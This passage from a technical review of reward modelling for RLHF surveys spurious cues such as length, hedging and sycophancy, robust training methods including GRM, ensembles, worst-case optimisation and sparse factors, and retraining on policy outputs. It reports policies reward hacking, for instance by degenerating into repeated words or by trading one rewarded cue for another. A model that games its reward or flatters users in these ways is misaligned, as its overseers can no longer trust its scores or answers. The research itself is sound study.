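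A more basic problem with CCS is that its loss does not single out truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe could set p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the property holds, and do the reverse when it does not. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question.

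They also showed that this happens in practice, using film reviews that a language model had to classify as positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of its probes learned to detect the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead stated what someone called Alice thought of the review, the probes learned Alice's opinion. Two standard clustering methods failed in the same way, which suggests that unsupervised methods of this kind find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations.

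A model fine-tuned on labels could also learn one of several rules, but the labels exclude any rule that often contradicts them. CCS uses no labels, so it works only if the intended standard happens to be the most prominent feature.

### Spurious cues in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the best-known cues from their preference data, especially length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how well this has worked in five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2. They used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and two correct ones, one concise and one padded to nearly three times its length. A model that judges correctness should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often.

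Of the five reward models, the oldest, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, favoured long answers. Several of the newer ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that a concise wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer mathematical answers. It is therefore no longer generally true that reward models favour length, but length still affects their scores. Language models used as judges also differ in whether they favour length more or less than people do. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, while Phi-4-mini favoured them by 2 points less.

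Two other cues had more consistent effects. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. To test for sycophancy, they took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The four newer models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 58% of cases, and the DeBERTa model in 63%. The newer models therefore still show the sycophancy found in GENIES, though less often than the older model.

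They then tried to remove each cue by finding its direction in the activations, much as Mass Mean Shift does, and subtracting it. This reduced the effects of length and hedging. It could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones, so the sycophancy cue seems to be entangled with information that the model needs.

Reward models also respond to style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they exaggerated one feature at a time, then compared reward models' scores with the majority choice of three people. The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases and the wordier version in 60.1%. People also liked lists, so the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs, but they disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested for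 jargon or vagueness. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Only 100 pairs per feature had human judgements, so the figures for single features are rough.

The training data partly explain this. When only one of two responses contained a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The imbalance for jargon is small, so the reward models seem to have exaggerated it.

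Test sets contain such cues too. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for shortcuts in RewardBench 2. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal was always the preferred response, and in another part, length and formatting identified many of the rejected responses. A reward model could therefore score well on these parts without judging content, although the search does not show that any model does. One remedy is to test only on pairs where the cue points to the wrong response. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses pairs in which people rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the preferred one and had at least as much formatting.

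Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the result. *R-Align* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to check the reasons. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave the right verdict for unsound reasons in 36.7% of cases, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. The written reasons may not have produced the verdict, so these rates are only indirect evidence of what the models rely on.

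Several training losses aim to remove a known bias such as length, but a policy may then exploit a different cue. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama policy against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each word. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already score lower. Shorter answers may also reduce accuracy directly, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

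Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another cue, even if the true quality of every response is known. Which of the two happened depends on the responses the policy later writes, so researchers have to train a policy or select responses using the corrected reward model, then measure several cues in the output. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases, and none reported enough to show that the bias was gone.

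## Robust training on a fixed set of labelled preferences

A length penalty addresses only length bias, and developers rarely know in advance which cue a policy will exploit. Several methods therefore aim for general robustness by changing how the reward model learns from its labelled pairs, without adding new ones. These methods are the strongest supervised baselines, so beating only plain Bradley–Terry training does not show that an unsupervised method can replace labels.

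Many of the results come from nearly the same experiment. Researchers train on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, often with Google's small Gemma 2B as the backbone. They use held-out pairs from the same collection as the in-distribution test. The shifted tests are HHH-Alignment (pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot answers) and RewardBench.

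### Protecting pretrained features

A reward model's new final layer, the reward head, starts with random weights. Early in training, gradients reach the backbone through these random weights, so the backbone's features change in partly arbitrary directions. The head then adapts to the changed features of the training pairs. The features of other inputs also change, but no training pair corrects the resulting scores.

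*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared training the whole network with training only the head on a frozen backbone. With 8,000 training pairs, training the whole network gave higher in-distribution accuracy (66.1% versus 62.2%) but lower accuracy on HHH-Alignment (65.1% versus 68.8%), one of two tests under distribution shift. Accuracy on the other, MT-Bench, was about the same. With 40,000 pairs or more, training the whole network did better on both shifted tests.

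Their remedy, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the backbone's original word-producing layer alongside the reward head. Both layers use the same hidden states, the network's internal activations, and training lowers a joint loss:

L = (1 − λ) · L_BT + λ · L_text, where L_text = −log σ(0.1 · log π(y⁺|x)).

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, π(y⁺|x) is the probability the word-producing layer gives the preferred response, and λ is 0.01. L_text falls as the preferred response becomes more probable, so minimizing it pushes the hidden states to keep the information needed to write text. If log π(y⁺|x) is −100, L_text is about 10 and adds 0.1 to the joint loss, while a reward model that scores both responses equally has a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69. Setting λ to zero or 0.1 gave worse results on the shifted tests.

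Yang and colleagues motivate the text term by imagining a reward model trained against a policy that maximizes the model's scores. To derive the loss above from that problem, they replace the policy's responses with the dataset's preferred responses and let the scores and the text probabilities vary separately. The method therefore has no guarantee of robustness against a real policy of that kind.

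With 400,000 pairs, GRM raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2% in-distribution, from 71.2% to 73.4% on MT-Bench and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment. A version that took its text from web pages, books and scientific papers did about equally well, which fits the idea that the text term works by preserving features. With 40,000 pairs, however, this generic text gave only half of GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment, so some of the gain came from using the preferred responses specifically.

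GRM also did better than plain training when Yang and colleagues optimised against the reward models. They trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter "gold" model, then used them to pick the best of up to 405 responses. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold score rose by 1.5 with GRM and by 0.5 with plain training. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the gold score soon fell with plain training but rose with GRM. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the smaller GRM on 68 of 100 prompts, and the policy trained with the plain reward model on 27.

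These results cover some policy-induced shift, at least over one short training run. GRM should help most when the pretrained features are already adequate for the new inputs, but it offers little protection when those features are the problem. Clymer and colleagues found that reward models make many of the same mistakes as a rule that picks the more predictable text, and a text-generation loss preserves the information that rule depends on.

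### Ensembles and weight averaging

Ensembles are an older way to make scores more robust, and developers also use them to estimate uncertainty. Averaging the scores of models trained with different random seeds cancels some of the errors that differ between them. Taking the minimum score is more cautious, because a response then scores highly only if every model rates it highly.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, averaging the scores of three reward models usually beat using a single model, though mostly by less than GRM did. With 40,000 training pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 70.3% for the single model, 72.2% for the average and 78.7% for GRM. Taking the minimum of the models' scores worked well in best-of-N sampling, but a policy trained against it answered a question about flying a kite by repeating two meaningless words. Eisenstein and colleagues had already concluded in the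 title of a 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring, because every model must score every response. Weight averaging avoids this by training several reward models from the same starting network and averaging their weights into a single model. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite a finding by Ramé and colleagues that the averaged model did better on shifted data than an ensemble of predictions. They also say that such merging fails under mild shifts, but they do not test it in their own experiments.

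Both techniques reduce errors that depend on chance, such as those caused by the random values in the reward head. They do little to correct for a cue that fits nearly all the training pairs, because every model in the group trains on those pairs and is likely to learn the cue.

### Training for the worst case

Mandal and colleagues' own method is distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst distribution within a fixed distance of the training data. The objective is

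min over r of max over D, with TV(D, D₀) ≤ ρ, of E_D[ −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) ].

Here D₀ is the distribution of the training pairs, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, and E_D is the average over D. TV is the total-variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The radius ρ is the largest share that may move. When ρ = 0, the objective is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

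Suppose 80% of the pairs are easy and 20% are hard, and a reward model has an average loss of 0.2 on the easy pairs and 1.0 on the hard ones. Its ordinary loss is 0.36. With a radius of 0.2, the worst case moves 20% of the total probability from easy pairs to hard ones, which makes the split 60 to 40 and raises the loss to 0.52. A second reward model has losses of 0.35 on easy pairs and 0.6 on hard ones. Robust training would favour this model over the first because its worst-case loss is only 0.45, even though its ordinary loss is higher, at 0.40.

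The algorithm weights pairs by their loss, so it needs no labels for "easy" and "hard". In each batch, it moves weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. In a batch of 16 with a radius of 0.2, the highest-loss pair's weight rises from 6% to 26%, and the three lowest-loss pairs get zero weight. Mandal and colleagues prove that this procedure approaches the lowest possible worst-case loss when the score is a linear function of fixed features. That assumption does not hold when all of the network's layers are trained.

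The table gives the RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained on 400,000 pairs. Each figure is an average over five runs with Gemma 2B, shown with its standard error. Chat-Hard consists of conversations in which the two responses differ subtly.

| Radius | All of RewardBench | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 |
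| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 |

The best radius, 0.2, raised the overall average by 0.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. The clearest change at that radius was a 2.5-point loss on Chat-Hard. The gain in reasoning was larger but less certain. In one run with a detailed breakdown, accuracy on the mathematics pairs rose from 47.7% to 61.7%, while the average for code rose by about 1 point. Wu and colleagues had shown that reward models can recognise the right answer in those mathematics pairs by its format, so part of the gain may come from a change in how the model responds to format. On the larger Mistral-7B backbone, plain training scored higher overall, at 79.3% compared with 78.8%.

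Beyond a radius of 0.2, accuracy dropped sharply and varied widely between runs. Mandal and colleagues attribute the drop to demanding robustness against too many distributions at once. Noisy labels probably make it worse, because at a radius of 0.4 the pair with the highest loss receives 46% of the weight in a batch of 16, and that pair will often be mislabelled.

The same reweighting helped direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model, even more. With Mistral-7B and a radius of 0.4, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 80.6% on HHH-Alignment and from 67.7% to 72.1% on MT-Bench. Plain DPO scored well below the ordinary reward models on the in-distribution test, so it had more room to improve.

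Reweighting covers changes in the proportions of what the data already contains, such as more coding questions or fewer easy ones. Policy-induced shift can easily go beyond this. If a policy starts writing half its answers in a style that made up 1% of the training distribution, 49% of the probability has moved, which is more than twice the best radius. If the training pairs contain no answers in that style, reweighting cannot add them.

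The experiment also raises the question of how much GRM improves on plain training. Mandal and colleagues followed Yang and colleagues' training procedure, with the same backbone, dataset and number of pairs, but their plain baseline scored 83.3% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 73.4% for Yang and colleagues' plain baseline and 79.8% for GRM. It also beat GRM by more than 3 points in-distribution. A different random subset of the data, or a different way of averaging the test's categories, may explain some of this. The test is also small. The reward-model scores that Mandal and colleagues report on it are all multiples of 1/216, which suggests 216 pairs and a standard error of nearly 3 points. Even so, the two plain baselines differ by 9.9 points, which is more than the 6.4 points GRM gained over Yang and colleagues' baseline.

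### Sparse non-negative factors

An ordinary reward head multiplies each feature of a response by a positive or negative weight and adds up the results. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replaced it with a sum in which nothing can be negative:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K.

Each θ is the strength of one factor in a particular response, and each Φ is the weight of that factor across all responses. The model has 1,024 factors. Suppose there were only three, with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.5. A response with strengths 2, 0 and 1 scores 2.5, and one with strengths 0, 3 and 1 scores 0.8. If the second factor tracks length, its small weight keeps the second, longer response from scoring higher. With a weight of 1, the longer response would score 3.5 and beat the first.

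The method is Bayesian. It learns a probability distribution for each strength and weight, and samples from these distributions during training. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for moving the distributions away from a starting assumption (the prior) that favours small values. A factor should therefore stay active only if it helps enough in predicting the labels. The aim is sparsity, with most factors at or near zero.

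Duan and colleagues compared the methods on two backbones, using 40,000 pairs. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Gemma 2B: in-distribution | HHH | MT-Bench | Gemma 2 2B: in-distribution | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 74.5 | 84.2 | 73.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 75.1 | 84.9 | 74.3 |
| GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 85.5 | 74.2 |
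| Non-negative factors | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 77.2 | 87.8 | 76.8 |

On Gemma 2B, the non-negative model beat Bradley–Terry by 5.4 points in-distribution, 13.3 on HHH-Alignment and 6.1 on MT-Bench. On Gemma 2, a newer backbone of similar size, the gains fell to 2.7, 3.6 and 3.5 points. GRM's advantage on HHH-Alignment also shrank, from 8.4 points to 1.3.

The larger gains depend on a weak baseline. Duan and colleagues' Bradley–Terry figures for Gemma 2B are identical to those published by Yang and colleagues, which suggests that they reused the numbers rather than retraining the baseline. With 400,000 pairs, the non-negative model scored 77.0%, 86.4% and 76.1% on the three tests. Mandal and colleagues' plain baseline, with the same backbone and amount of data, scored 76.5%, 83.3% and 72.7%. Comparisons between laboratories are rough, but the differences of 0.5, 3.1 and 3.4 points are closer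 to the gains on Gemma 2 and are probably a better guide to what the method adds.

It is also unclear which part of the method produces the gains. When Duan and colleagues made the penalty ten times weaker, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7%, compared with 72.5% at the usual strength and 64.5% for Bradley–Terry. The non-negative structure or the random draws may therefore matter more than the penalty.

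The method worked well even when many labels were wrong. After the researchers flipped a quarter of the 40,000 labels, the non-negative model scored 78.3% on HHH-Alignment, compared with 61.5% for plain training. A sparse model has fewer ways to memorise isolated errors. However, it can still learn a cue that accompanies the better response throughout the data, because the cue predicts the labels and nothing in the loss distinguishes it from real quality.

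Duan and colleagues tested for length bias on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse response is longer and better formatted. Robust training reduced the correlation between length and score to 0.12, from 0.49 with plain training. But accuracy rose by only 2.7 points, to about 36%, so the model still usually scored the worse response higher. It probably relied on formatting or some other cue instead of length.

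The results from trained policies are weaker than they first appear. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points, but their averages for the untrained policies do not match the individual scores. Recalculating the averages from those scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from two benchmarks, one of trivia and one of reading comprehension. In a separate test, two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained policy's answer 51% of the time and the untrained policy's 31%. That comparison shows that the training helped, but not that it helped more than training with a plain reward model would have.

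### Reward models that write a judgement

Generative reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Because they can state and apply criteria, developers hope they will transfer more widely than a network that returns only a number. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final verdict matches the label. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy changes as the training data grows to cover more subjects. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for a 7-billion-parameter model on four tests per subject.

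| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| Mathematics and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| All three | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| All three, with RM-OPD | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |

Training on mathematics alone improved judgements of code by 5.6 points but made judgements of safety 3.7 points worse. Checking a proof is much like checking the logic of a program, whereas a safety judgement may require preferring a polite refusal to an accurate answer. Adding safety data fixed the safety scores but lowered the mathematics score by 3 points. That drop may be partly chance, since another model that Su and colleagues trained only on mathematics scored 86.9%, which also differs by 3 points from the score of the mathematics-only model in the table.

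To avoid this interference, RM-OPD trains a separate specialist for each subject and then combines the three in one student model. The student writes a judgement, and the specialist for that subject computes the probability it would have given each word. Training makes a word more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the specialist gave it a lower one. The student therefore gets a signal for every word of its reasoning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one signal for the whole judgement. The specialists also receive written criteria that the student does not see.

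Mathematical judgements made up 63% of the student's training text because they were longer than the others, and this gave mathematics more weight in the loss. Su and colleagues therefore rebalanced the loss to weight each subject equally. Without that step, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code and 2.5 points lower on safety, but the same on mathematics.

The gains were much smaller on subjects outside the training data. Accuracy on ordinary chat was 59.4% before training, 58.1% after ordinary training on all three subjects and 61.0% with RM-OPD. On creative writing, RM-OPD scored 5.3 points higher than ordinary training when picking the best of several responses, but 2.8 points lower when comparing pairs. Written reasoning therefore did not remove the need for labels from each new subject.

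The "OP" in RM-OPD, short for "on-policy", describes the judgements that the reward model writes. The responses it judges come from a fixed dataset of about 74,000 pairs. The method can combine what is learned from those pairs about several subjects, but it cannot correct errors on responses that only a later policy would write. Correcting those errors would take fresh data from that policy.

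## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs

The direct way to fix a reward model's errors on a later policy's responses is to have people compare those responses and retrain the reward model on their choices. This is expensive, so several groups have tried to get the same benefit from the policy's outputs without new human labels.

### New human labels on current outputs

To counter distribution shift, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy trained, using labellers' comparisons of samples from the latest policy. They collected labels faster at the start, so three-quarters of the labels gathered during training came in the first half.

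For comparison, they trained a policy using the same number of labels, all on the original model's outputs. Labellers preferred the summaries from the policy with fresh labels 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, fresh labels made no difference. The size of the gap is uncertain because results varied considerably between training runs, and repeating runs with human labellers was expensive.

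Labelling, reward-model training and policy training had to run at the same time, and a bug in one stopped the other two. A careless labeller's choices could also reach the reward model before anyone noticed them. The policy ended up mostly copying whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Fresh labels train the reward model on new responses, but they cannot correct a mistake that the labellers keep making.

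Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches, and later projects did so. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a cycle in which crowdworkers compare responses from the best policy so far. Anthropic's researchers then train new reward models and policies on the old and new comparisons together.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the policy improved, annotators rated many more pairs as nearly equal, so each later label probably carried less information. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, calls repeated labelling effective but expensive and time-consuming.

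### How fresh data changes the error bound

Tang and colleagues' upper bound on the reward model's error helps explain why fresh labels work. It multiplies the model's training error by a factor for how far the policy has moved. This reward-shift term is one of three in a larger bound on the gap between the objective measured on a sample of responses and the true objective. The other two account for the sample's limited size and the common practice of clipping extreme values in the KL penalty.

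Sampling more prompts and responses reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct any errors the reward model makes in scoring the policy's responses.

Preference data can lower the reward-shift term by improving the reward model's fit to its training distribution, or by moving that distribution closer to the policy. Tang and colleagues give no rule for dividing a labelling budget between the two, but their formula shows how much the second can help. If a share c of the training responses comes from the current policy, and the prompts stay the same, the factor cannot exceed 1/√c. With a quarter of the responses from the current policy, it is at most 2, however far the policy has moved.

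In the earlier example, where the policy came to write a rare kind of answer half the time, the factor was about 5. The factor would have been about 1.6 if a fifth of the training responses had come from that policy.

The error being multiplied is the gap between the reward model's scores and true quality, so wrong labels can increase it. Replacing human labels with automatic ones brings the training distribution closer to the policy's but also adds labelling mistakes, so whether it helps depends on how many of the automatic labels are right.

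### Reward Learning on Policy

Lang and colleagues' framework, Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), keeps its original labelled pairs and adds the policy's own answers. All its models start from LLaMA-7B, and training has five steps:

1. Annotators compare two answers to each of 10,000 instructions.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those 10,000 pairs.
3. They train a policy against this reward model on 20,000 other instructions, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
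4. The policy writes ten answers to each of the 20,000 instructions, and the researchers train a new reward model on these answers together with the 10,000 labelled pairs.
5. They train a new policy against the new reward model, starting from the same fine-tuned model as in step 3.

Ordinary RLHF stops after step 3. The answers from step 4 are unlabeled, so one variant of RLP uses them in a mutual-information loss, and the other, which did better, turns them into synthetic preference pairs.

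To make a pair, the method clusters the ten answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same cluster if a network judges that each implies the other. If the largest cluster holds fewer than five answers, the method discards the instruction. Otherwise, the preferred answer is the one in that cluster that the old reward model scores highest, and the rejected answer is a random one from outside the cluster.

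One instruction that passed this test asked for synonyms of "tenacious", and seven of the ten answers fell into the largest cluster. Suppose those seven all offer "persistent" and "determined", and the highest score the old reward model gives any of them is 1.4. The other three answers offer different words and score 0.4, 0.9 and 1.9. The method uses the answer that scored 1.4 as the preferred answer and picks one of the other three at random as the rejected answer.

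If the clusters pick the answer scored 0.4, the old reward model's ranking already matches the new label, and its Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is only 0.31. If they pick the answer scored 1.9, its ranking contradicts the label and the loss is 0.97. The new pairs therefore add the most training signal when the clusters contradict the old scores.

This relies on self-consistency, the idea that the answer a model gives most often is probably correct. The idea makes sense for a sum or a factual question, where wrong answers tend to differ from one another, but it is much weaker for open-ended requests. When the instruction was to describe the life and reign of Charles II, all ten answers fell into separate clusters, so the method discarded the instruction. The threshold removes many such cases, but as a result the reward model can learn little about open-ended writing from the synthetic pairs.

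Agreement can also be uninformative when the instruction passes. Nine of the ten answers to a request to summarise a news article in a tweet fell in one cluster, probably because the article determines the content. The clusters do not separate a good tweet from a clumsy one with the same meaning.

Overoptimisation is a more serious problem for self-consistency. By step 4 the policy has already trained against the old reward model, so its most common answer may be one that this reward model overrates. If eight of ten answers contain the same false claim, they can form the largest cluster, and the new reward model learns to prefer answers that make the claim. Human labellers could reject the claim, but self-consistency only measures how well the policy's answers agree with each other.

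### How much the synthetic labels contribute

Lang and colleagues compared their labels with those of the AlpacaFarm benchmark's simulated annotator, a set of prompted language models that stands in for people. They also trained policies using other methods of labelling the new answers. To compute the win rates, the simulated annotator compared each policy's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on AlpacaFarm's 805 instructions.

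| Source of the synthetic labels | Label accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | – | 46.8% |
| The policy judges two of its own answers | 52% | 46.0% |
| The old reward model ranks two answers | 56% | 48.9% |
| Clusters, keeping every instruction | 55% | 48.7% |
| Clusters, keeping only instructions that pass the threshold | 59% | 50.2% |

The synthetic labels agree with the annotator 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The next best method, ranking with the old reward model, reached 56%. The policy's direct judgements, a form of AI feedback, were barely better than chance, though a stronger judge than a 7-billion-parameter model would probably have done better.

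RLP also beat PPO on two smaller benchmarks, by 50.5% to 47.5% on LLMBar and by 62.5% to 57.5% on Vicuna. With human preference data and human judges, its win rate on AlpacaFarm was 57.4%, compared with 55.1% for PPO. The PPO figures for AlpacaFarm come from the benchmark's original paper, so different people may have judged the two policies. The differences are also small enough that they could be due to chance.

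The most informative comparison is with the version that used the old reward model's ranking. Its labels added no preference information to what the old reward model already had, yet its win rate was 2.1 points above PPO's. RLP's gain was 3.4 points, so more than half of it may not come from the clusters. The remaining 1.3 points amount to about ten of the 805 instructions.

Part of the gain may come from repeating the process. RLP's final policy starts afresh in step 5, so it does not train for longer than the PPO policy. But its reward model is trained on more pairs, and a second reward model is likely to have somewhat different errors from the first. A PPO baseline with a second reward model trained on the same 10,000 pairs would show how much of the gain comes from starting again.

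Length may explain some of the rest. The preferred answers in the synthetic pairs averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. In one pair that Lang and colleagues print, both answers define artificial intelligence reasonably well, but the preferred one has four sentences and the other has two. They describe the longer answer as more comprehensive, and longer answers sometimes are. But if the old reward model favours longer answers, choosing its top-scoring answer from each cluster passes that preference on to the new model.

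Developers can look for such cues by comparing preferred and rejected responses before training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a social chatbot that went through 15 versions, describes regular checks of this kind on length, formatting and emoji. The chatbot's developers also track these features in the policy's outputs after each training stage.

RLP is meant to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's responses, but Lang and colleagues do not report the retrained model's accuracy on those responses. They report the accuracy of the synthetic labels and the win rates of the final policies. A higher win rate could mean that the reward model is more accurate, or that it has learned more of what the simulated annotator likes.

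Ackermann and colleagues got less favourable results when they independently re-implemented the synthetic-preference variant with smaller backbones, using a gold reward model to provide labels and evaluate results. RLP had a lower win rate than PPO in three of four settings. On summaries, RLP scored 57.1% against PPO's 62.9% with Pythia 1B, and 72.8% against 80.5% with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On chatbot instructions, it scored 60.8% against 66.1% with Qwen, but 23.6% against 21.3% with Pythia.

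Their version of RLP accepted an instruction if four of ten answers agreed, and in the summary tests it had trained on 200,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for PPO. Only the first setting had more than one run, and RLP's results there varied widely. The test therefore does not refute the original result, but it gives no sign that the gain carries over to other models and tasks.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) proposes a simpler source of labels. After each round of policy training, it pairs an answer from the new policy with one from the old policy and trains the reward model to prefer the new one. These labels are right as long as each round improves the policy. They are least reliable once overoptimisation sets in, when the reward model most needs correcting, because the newer answer is then often the worse one.

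### Confidence-filtered pseudo-labels

A reward model can also label new pairs itself and train only on the labels it assigns with high confidence. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this method called SSRM. Its main reward models take both responses together and output the probability that the first is better. The researchers train such a model on a small labelled set, then use it to label the remaining pairs. They keep only labels with a probability of at least 0.8 and retrain the model on these and the human labels. They repeat this three times.

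The argument depends on the filter. As He and colleagues point out, a model trained on all its own predictions should perform as it did before. The version that Lang and colleagues tested used the old reward model's rankings without such a filter, so its 2.1-point gain is harder to attribute to the labels.

He and colleagues took about 700,000 pairs from eight public preference datasets and hid most of the labels. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

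| Backbone | Share of labels used | Labelled pairs only | After three rounds of SSRM | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1/4 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1/16 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

SSRM closed about three-quarters of the gap to full labelling with Gemma and nearly nine-tenths with Llama. A policy trained on data labelled by the SSRM-improved Gemma reward model also gave better answers than one trained on data labelled by the other Gemma reward model. GPT-4 gave its answers an average of 2.29 on the ten-point MT-Bench scale, compared with 1.76 for the other policy's.

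Each round also trains the model on the human-labelled pairs again, whereas the baseline's training stopped after the first stage. The comparison does not include a model trained for as many rounds on the labelled pairs alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the new labels from that of extra training.

Self-training can preserve a model's mistakes. Gemma scored 36.0% on Chat-Hard before SSRM and 35.7% after it, both well below chance. He et al. attribute this to a conflict between a preference for long answers, which helps on ordinary chat, and a preference for short answers, which helps on Chat-Hard. The larger Llama model rose from 40.8% to 59.2% on the same test, so larger models can sometimes overcome their early errors.

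These results concern a shortage of labels, not distribution shift, because the unlabelled pairs came from the same datasets as the labelled ones. Under policy-induced shift, the filter would depend on the reward model being well calibrated on responses it has never seen. If it were overconfident, as in LeVine and colleagues' translation tests, a threshold of 0.8 would let through many wrong labels. SSRM did improve Gemma's calibration in He and colleagues' tests, but the model was underconfident beforehand.

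### MetaRM

*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's responses without deciding which of them is better. As the policy trains, the reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt move closer together. Dou, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model no longer distinguishes between the responses, and they try to restore the spread while still training on the original labels. An earlier version appeared in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024).

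They measure the spread over k responses s₁, …, s_k to a prompt x as

J = (2/k²) · Σ σ( |r(x, sᵢ) − r(x, sⱼ)| ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. For two responses with equal scores, J is 0.25. If their scores differ by 1, it is about 0.37.

Each training step first moves the reward model's weights slightly in the direction that increases J on the policy's responses. At these temporary weights, it computes the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled pairs. It then applies that gradient to the original weights. The aim is to learn more from those labelled pairs that also help separate the new responses.

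J depends only on the size of the gap between two scores, so swapping the scores leaves it unchanged. A reward model that confidently ranks every new pair of responses wrongly has the same J as one that ranks them all correctly by the same margins. Only the labelled pairs train the model to prefer the better response, and they come from the old distribution.

Close scores are also not always a fault. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, and similar responses should have similar scores. On unfamiliar responses, a narrow gap may correctly reflect uncertainty, and widening it could worsen overconfidence.

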